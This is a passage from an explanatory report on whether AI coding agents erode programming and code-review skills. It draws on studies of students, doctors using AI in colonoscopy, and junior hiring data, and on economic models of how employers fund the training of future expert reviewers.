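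Asking for explanations didn't clearly help. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent, about the same as those who pasted in the instructions. This conflicts with the 86 percent in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but that figure comes from only two people. The type of question may explain the difference, since asking for an explanation of a whole project takes less thought than asking about one puzzling line. Both experiments are too small to settle whether asking for explanations helps.

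Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understood one program, not whether they became better programmers. A professional who reviews hundreds of changes might still build skill even if each one teaches little, but only by reading them closely. After output tripled at He's company, the typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before.

In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better. This suggests that people learn most from reviewing if they have already learned to program in some other way. Starting people's careers with review work could therefore be a poor way to train reviewers.

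### Longer periods and experienced developers

Studies of whole courses are less worrying than the one-hour experiments. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses, covering 1,069 students. When AI was not allowed in the final test, students who had learned with it did about as well as those who had learned without it (effect size −0.06, plausible range −0.36 to 0.24). Students who could keep using AI in the test did better, with an effect size of 0.76.

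The loss Shen and Tamkin found is well outside that range. One likely reason is that a course has teachers, exercises and an exam to study for, while participants in the trial had 35 minutes and were told to hurry. Paid work is often more like the trial than like a course, but the courses are evidence that AI need not stop people from learning if somebody organises it.

All ten studies were of students, and Maier and colleagues call for long-term research on whether experienced developers lose skill. Existing research on experienced developers is mostly about how they work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. These developers planned before using an agent, checked everything it produced, and did not consider agents suitable for complex tasks. People who work this way still practice the hard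 parts. But the research dates from 2025, and by May 2026 Sumner was using agents to translate more than half a million lines of Bun.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found that their work shifted modestly towards verification, but it recorded their impressions and did not test their skill. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) comes closer to testing skill, because it separately scored how well ten experienced developers understood the solution and the process that led to it. Ten people are too few to show much about the profession, but the same scoring could be useful in a longer study.

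The strongest warnings come from operations, the work of keeping software running after release. Great Circle (2026) argues that an engineer who has just been troubleshooting a service will notice when something looks odd. If AI handles the routine trouble, the engineer loses that familiarity first and the skill of structured debugging later. InfoQ (2026) describes the same problem as the "leftover principle", in which people have less practice but must still fix the unusual failures that remain after automation resolves the easy ones.

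The worry that automation erodes skill is much older than AI coding. In a talk published by InfoQ, a speaker quotes the concern that people who monitor automated systems rely on skills they learned by doing the work manually, and that later generations won't have those skills. As an encouraging case, the speaker mentions that hardly anyone now writes assembly, the low-level code that compilers produce, and most programmers get by without it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an AI agent can misunderstand what its user wants.

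Kalache (2025), in *From Vibes to Outages*, likewise warned that developers are becoming less familiar with their own code. Kalache works for Rootly, which sells tools for handling outages, and so has some commercial interest in the problem. None of these accounts measures developers' skill before and after AI took over, so they show how skill could fade but not how much it has faded.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

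The best-known measurements of skill loss come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. A fall in that share can mean that doctors are missing more adenomas. The share isn't a detection rate in the sense used for code, because nobody knows how many adenomas each patient had.

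*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software after its introduction with examinations from the three months before. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so a lack of training can't explain the fall.

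Differences between the patients might explain some of it, because the study was observational and the groups before and after differed in sex and in their use of sedation. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably went unmeasured. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to critics, published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

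A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
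|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences among patients, the less experienced doctors were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than before. The AI had helped them while it was on, but they had learned little that lasted. For the experienced doctors, the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, from 28 to about 23 percent.

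Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. Doctors who are used to on-screen markings may search less actively without forgetting how to search. In an earlier experiment that both Zhou and Pedersen cite, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI marked it.

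By October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That study is relevant to code because code reviewers also switch between changes that an AI reviewer has marked and changes it hasn't, and they might read the unmarked ones less actively. But finding a growth on a screen depends on watching closely, while finding the flaw in the order page depends on knowing what the page should not allow. That knowledge may fade more slowly, or a reviewer who has always relied on AI may never acquire it.

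### Practices that might preserve skill

Planting defects addresses the lack of feedback most directly. If a company planted a defect in one of every 50 changes, the reviewer with 1,000 changes a year would encounter 20 additional subtle defects. At a 40 percent detection rate, the reviewer would miss 12 of these and learn about each one, compared with learning about two real misses a year. More frequent defects might also keep reviewers more alert.

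In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with 917 students in a first programming course in New Zealand. Students described a program in words, and an AI model wrote it. When the code was correct, the platform usually replaced it with a version that had a small bug, such as a loop that started one place past the end of a list. Students could then see which test had failed.

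Students edited the code directly 68 percent of the time when their first problem in a task was a planted bug, compared with 45 percent when it was the AI's own mistake. They often responded to the AI's own mistakes by rewriting their request. They also said planted bugs gave them useful practice in reading and debugging code. But they knew from the failed test that something was wrong, so they were practising repair more than detection. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't test the students' skill later.

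Feedback seemed to help in Dissanayake's experiment. The planted defects passed the supplied checks, so the task was closer to what a reviewer faces. No study has yet followed professional reviewers to see whether practicing on planted defects for months makes them better at finding real ones.

Doctors who responded to the Polish study often favour regular periods without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them, along with separate records of how well people perform with and without AI. They argue that doctors can reasonably practise a task less once AI does it reliably, as long as they keep enough skill to notice when the AI is wrong. Nobody in this exchange had tested whether periods without AI preserve that skill.

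Such periods may also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. A restricted assistant like Balepur's chatbot is a possible compromise, because people still have to write the code. But when asked whether they would want it for new tasks, its users rated it only 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the agent and 4.1 for the option of switching between the two.

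A company could also require reviewers to explain a change in their own words before approving it. This ought to expose approvals by people who haven't understood the code, but none of these experiments tested such a rule. The nearest evidence is from Shen and Tamkin's trial, where the few people who questioned the AI about its code had high quiz scores. Balepur's method could help enforce the rule, since a language model wrote the questions about each student's program. Two students who tried a sample of the recall questions without seeing the code got 38 percent right, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so the answers weren't easy to guess.

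AI tools could do some of the teaching. Anthropic points to learning modes in its own Claude Code and in ChatGPT, but the trial didn't test them. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that developers used to learn as a by-product of searching for answers and weighing alternatives, and that agents should now be designed to help them keep learning. This is only a proposal, and it has to overcome the same impatience that leads people to accept code without reading it.

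Companies can also assign reviews to people who would learn from them. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that favouring learners reduced the expertise available in reviews by up to 27 percent. A method that instead aimed for at least two people to know each file raised expertise by about 3 percent and reduced the number of files at risk from staff departures by 28 percent. The researchers measured how familiar people were with the files, not whether they caught more defects.

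## Where the next experienced reviewers come from

Good training methods only help people who get hired. Most experienced reviewers began as junior developers, so if employers hire fewer juniors now, there will be fewer experienced reviewers in five or ten years. In the US, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other young workers. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

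### From junior developer to trusted reviewer

A junior developer usually starts with small repairs and tests, and learns from senior colleagues' reviews of that work. Juniors who get to know one part of the code base begin to review changes to it. After several years, colleagues trust them to approve changes to the code that handles payments or passwords.

Working near experienced colleagues seems to help younger engineers a lot. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a Fortune 500 company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other companies were also more likely to hire them away.

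That last result is bad news for the company that did the training. Suppose training a junior to be a reviewer costs $60,000, mostly in senior colleagues' time, and makes their work worth $40,000 more a year. At the old salary, the company would recover its money in 18 months. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer a $30,000 raise and still gain $10,000 a year. If the first company matches the offer, it needs six years to recover the cost. The economist Gary Becker used this problem to explain why companies spend too little on skills that workers can take elsewhere.

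Companies train people anyway because juniors do useful work while they learn. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, gives the example of law firms that bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. The equivalent work in software is writing tests, making simple repairs and building routine features, all of which AI agents now do cheaply. If juniors' work no longer covers the cost of teaching them, an employer loses money on training even before a rival tries to hire them.

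### How a shortage builds up

The number of experts changes each year as some leave and others qualify:

experts next year = experts now × (1 − share who leave) + juniors × share who qualify

Suppose there are 1,000 experts, 5 percent leave each year, and employers hire 100 juniors a year, half of whom become experts. Fifty experts leave and fifty join each year, so the total stays the same. If employers then hire only 50 juniors a year, 25 become experts. The total falls to about 800 after ten years and eventually approaches 500, where 25 leave and 25 join each year.

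This version assumes that juniors qualify within a year. The last column of the table assumes that training takes five years and that employers go back to hiring 100 juniors after ten years.

| Years after the cut | Juniors qualify within a year, hiring stays halved | Training takes five years, hiring recovers after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 887 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 799 | 887 |
| 15 | 732 | 799 |
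| 20 | 679 | 845 |
| 30 | 607 | 907 |

In the last column, nothing seems wrong for five years. Employers correct their mistake in year 10, but the number of experts keeps falling until year 15 because the smaller groups of trainees are still moving through training. Twenty years after the correction, there are still 9 percent too few experts.

Keeping experts for longer would help. If only 2.5 percent left each year, 25 new experts would replace them. But if the kind of overwork curl's maintainers described raised departures to 8 percent, the number of experts would fall towards 625 even with junior hiring at its old level. The model also holds the need for experts constant, whereas pull requests at He's company tripled in about a year.

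### What has happened to junior hiring

The most detailed figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

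The gap was about 15 percent in July 2025, according to a report on the study by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). It comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The figure compares groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers in these occupations lost their jobs.

These occupations include many besides programming. For software alone, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US job listings rose 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers fell 20 percent. If the number of people who qualify as experts each year also fell by 20 percent, the 1,000 experts in the model would drop to about 920 after ten years and eventually to 800. This loss would be serious but much slower than headlines about the end of junior jobs suggest.

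*AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes a collapse in New York City job postings for new computer science graduates. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that entry-level hiring is 15 percent lower at start-ups built around AI than at similar companies without it. The consultancy PwC has found that entry-level roles asking for senior skills are growing while other entry-level roles decline. Employers who ask beginners for senior skills are relying on someone else to have trained them.

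### How much of the fall is due to AI

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Many technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic. Either could have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) addressed both explanations in the November 2025 version of the payroll study. They adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, such as a general hiring freeze, and still found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The result held when they left out technology companies. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

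However, adjusting for company-wide changes can't remove a shock that falls mainly on a company's junior programmers. The August 2026 revision gives more reasons for caution. According to Huxiu, the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger than in some national surveys. With the improved data, the results that adjust for each company's overall hiring are also more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

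Other studies disagree about AI's effect on jobs and pay. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that companies adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other companies, with no change for senior staff. But Ide also cites a US study that found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers, and a Danish one that found little effect on earnings despite widespread use of chatbots.

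AI has probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can yet say how much. How long the fall lasts matters more for the supply of reviewers. If interest rates and earlier over-hiring are the main causes, junior hiring should recover, and the damage from a few small groups of trainees would be limited. If AI is the main cause, the gap will probably keep widening as the tools improve. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) publishes a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI, which could give a much earlier warning than a count of experts.

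### When AI takes the work that juniors learn from

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a similar model for the whole economy. They track people's stock of experience instead of the number of experts. In the simplest version of their model,

yearly change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the rate at which experience is lost. Experience settles at (routine work + simulated practice)/d, so it falls when AI takes over routine work unless people practise more in some other way. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

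The loss makes oversight more expensive, because they assume that

cost of checking = wage × time until an error shows ÷ experience

If experience halves and wages stay the same, checking costs twice as much. Owners then use the AI's work unchecked when checking it would cost more than they are willing to pay.

The first equation leaves out time spent checking AI's work, so it makes the strong assumption that reviewers learn nothing from reviewing. Suppose people spend 60 percent of their time on routine work and 30 percent on checking, and AI changes this to 20 and 70 percent. The table shows how the result varies with the amount people learn from checking, with d at 0.1 and no simulated practice.

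| What an hour of checking teaches, compared with an hour of routine work | Experience before | Experience after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as Catalini and colleagues assume | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Half as much | 7.5 | 5.5 | 27% |
| Just as much | 9 | 9 | None |

The last row is probably too hopeful for beginners, because AI users learned less in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The first row is too bleak for people who investigate faults closely, but it may be about right for people who approve code silently. The danger is real, but its size depends on how people check the code.

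Catalini and colleagues also argue that experts train their own replacements, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, AI's stock of knowledge grows partly through research and partly by the amount

β × time experts spend steering and checking AI

where β is the rate at which companies capture what experts do and turn it into data for AI. An expert who refuses to take part achieves little, because another will accept the pay.

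Code review fits this argument well because repositories already store every comment and correction. But β is probably lower for subtle failures than for routine ones. A review comment on the pottery shop's order page would record that customers must not see one another's orders, but not what made the reviewer think to check. If β were high for subtle failures too, AI reviewers would need less human help, and fewer experts might be enough.

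### When training a junior still pays

Garicano and Luis Rayo, another economist, ask when an employer can still profit from training somebody. In Garicano and Rayo (2025), *Training in the Age of AI*, the answer depends on a ratio:

R = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If R is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If R is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can eliminate it.

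A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A trainee has no money to pay for lessons and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The employer keeps everything the trainee produces, and holds back some knowledge so that the trainee has a reason to stay. If both discount the future at a rate r, the trainee will stay as long as their skill grows by r a year. With T years of training, the value today of everything the employer receives is

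T × e^(−rT) × a fully trained worker's yearly output

This is highest when T is 1/r, and the trainee starts at 1/e of the final skill level. At a discount rate of 20 percent, training lasts five years. But if AI can already do more than 1/e of what an expert can, nobody will want a trainee who starts that low. Trainees then have to start at a higher level, so the employer has less to teach them in exchange for work. Training lasts ln(R)/r years, which is 3.5 years if R is 2 and two years if R is 1.5. Garicano (2025) adds in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest when taking on a trainee is expensive, since shorter training gives the employer less time to recover the cost.

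AI can raise or lower R because it raises the level a beginner has to reach but also makes experts more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls the result "a race between the two". The article suggests that a company compare what a highly trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone, which is close to the definition in Garicano and Rayo's earlier abstract.

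By that measure, code review may be in trouble. In the *Lights-off* test, the best AI agent caught 72 percent of the bugs, and people and AI together would have caught 82 percent, a ratio of only 1.14. The ratio would exceed e only if each extra bug people caught were worth about 12 times as much as one the agent caught. Catching a flaw that exposes customers' data could plausibly be worth that much, but an owner who bears little of the harm has little reason to train anyone to do it.

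Employers probably have less control over what people learn than the model assumes. A programmer can study open-source code at home and ask an AI system to explain it, while a trainee lawyer can't easily practise on real clients. But few people can learn a company's private code base outside the company.

### Who juniors learn from

Even if the number of junior jobs holds up, the next generation could still be less skilled. In Ide's model, each expert needs N tasks done, machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. Each novice learns by working with the expert and later becomes exactly as skilled. When more novices work with the best experts, skill spreads faster. From one generation to the next, output grows by a factor of

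(N − I)^θ

where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If machines take over another Δ tasks, growth falls to

(N − I − Δ)^θ

The best experts then hire fewer novices, and the other novices work for less skilled experts. Everyone still has a job, but the novices learn from worse teachers on average.

In Ide's numerical example, N is 2.7, I is 1, Δ is 0.5 and θ is 0.5. Extra automation cuts growth from about 30 percent a generation to about 10 percent. Output is at first 68 percent higher than it would have been without the extra automation, because machines are more productive and more experts can afford to operate. That lead is gone after three generations, and after four, output is 16 percent lower.

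Novices would gladly pay the best experts to train them, but they can't pay enough. They have no savings, can't borrow against the skills they will learn, and can't accept a wage below zero. Junior developers earn well above zero, so in principle they could accept lower pay. In the November 2025 payroll study, however, companies had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less.

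The result reverses if AI lets each expert run many more projects and take on more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. Sumner's translation of Bun is an example of an expert using AI to greatly increase output without any juniors.

### Whether AI can train people faster

The best reply to these models is that people may no longer need years of routine work to become experts. An AI tutor could give a trainee a hundred checkout pages in a month, each with a hidden flaw, and explain the flaw afterwards. Catalini and colleagues expect such simulated practice to help people become experts sooner, and it is the main remedy in their model.

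It would take a lot of time, though. To keep experience at 6 in the earlier example after routine work has fallen to 20 percent of people's time, they would need to spend another 40 percent on simulated practice, which is two days a week of producing nothing for their employer. Better simulations would reduce the time needed, but somebody would still have to pay for it.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn on the job. Garicano describes a study of 5,179 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34 percent and helped them learn faster. Support work gives quick feedback, however, because customers soon say whether an answer solved their problem. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from what they can do afterwards without it. Novices often gain the most while using AI, but they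 also risk skipping the effort that builds expertise.

Intensive courses are another option. *AI Technicians* (2025) describes a full-time programme with 15 to 25 trainees a year, whose knowledge test scores rose over each term. These gains are encouraging, but a knowledge test can't show whether a trainee would notice the flaw in the order page.

In the stock model, faster training shortens the delay before a change in hiring affects the number of experts, but it doesn't raise the long-run number unless more people qualify. If better teaching allowed all juniors to qualify instead of half, employers could hire half as many and still have 1,000 experts.

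### Whether cleanup can be a first job

Cleanup might replace the work juniors have lost, since AI tools produce plenty of faulty code to practise on. In Ide's model, new kinds of work for novices speed up the spread of skill if novices are productive enough at them. With the numbers above, they would have to be about 1.7 times as productive at the new tasks as machines were at the old ones.

Few beginners could meet that standard in cleanup. Silicon Continent describes a "supervision threshold", below which people compete with AI and above which they can direct it. Its examples of work above the threshold include noticing subtle security flaws in AI-written code. Cleanup clients have usually tried an AI tool, so they want somebody who can do what it couldn't. Most of the people who gain from AI jobs on Upwork already have experience.

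A beginner who did win a freelance cleanup job would have nobody to learn from, because the client usually can't read the code. An established team could teach a beginner, but at a cost. If Slopfix's three engineers paid a trainee $1,000 of their $10,000 weekly fee, each would give up about $333 a week, or about $13,000 over 40 weeks, plus the time they spent teaching. The trainee could then leave and compete with them.

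Cleanup could still be a good second job. A developer with two or three years in one company's code base would know enough to diagnose faults, and in cleanup work would see many more kinds of failure than most employees do. For beginners, the most promising setting is probably a larger firm where they list a product's features and write tests while a senior colleague beside them diagnoses the faults.

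### Ways to pay for training

In a paid shadow review, a trainee reviews a change separately from the senior reviewer, and the two then compare notes. Suppose a trainee who earns $40 an hour reviews five changes a day for 15 minutes each, then discusses each one for 10 minutes with a senior reviewer who earns $64 an hour. That costs about $137 a day, or $30,000 over 220 working days.

Keeping 1,000 experts in the stock model with five-year training would take 500 trainees at a time. The shadow reviews would cost $15 million a year, or $15,000 per expert, about 11 percent of a median developer's salary. This assumes that the trainees' other work covers the rest of their pay, and much of the financing problem depends on whether it does. If AI made that work worthless, employers would have to fund the trainees' whole salaries, and the cost would rise to about $47,500 per expert, or 36 percent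 of the median salary.

There are several ways to share the bill.

| Method | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship with lower pay after training | The trainee | Hard to enforce if the trainee leaves |
| Group of companies that train together | Its members | Companies outside the group can still poach |
| Levy on all employers | Every employer, whether or not it trains | Money may go to existing staff instead of beginners |
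| Public grants, loans or wage refunds | Taxpayers, or trainees if they repay a loan | Employers may claim money for training they would have done anyway |

A levy deals most directly with poaching, since a company that trains nobody still has to contribute. But the results of Britain's levy, which began in 2017, are discouraging. In the first full academic year afterwards, the number of new apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter. Employers also spent much of the money on advanced courses for existing staff.

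Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs for certified training in skills that require judgement, according to Silicon Continent. On the figures above, a 90 percent refund would cut the salary cost of a trainee from about $83,000 a year to $8,300. But it is easier to certify a course than years of working beside an expert, so the design of such a scheme matters as much as its budget. Work Shift argues for apprenticeships that combine pay with learning on the job.

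Rayo prefers to improve education so that graduates start out more skilled than AI. That would lower the cost to employers, but AI keeps improving, and universities can't teach the details of a company's private systems. The case for public money is stronger for code review than for most occupations, because many of the people a good reviewer protects are customers who never pay for the review.

Money also can't replace the experts' time. With 1,000 experts and 500 trainees, the shadow reviews would take each expert about 25 minutes a day. If the number of experts had already fallen to 500 and employers doubled the number of trainees to recover, each expert would spend 100 minutes a day teaching, more than a fifth of an eight-hour day.
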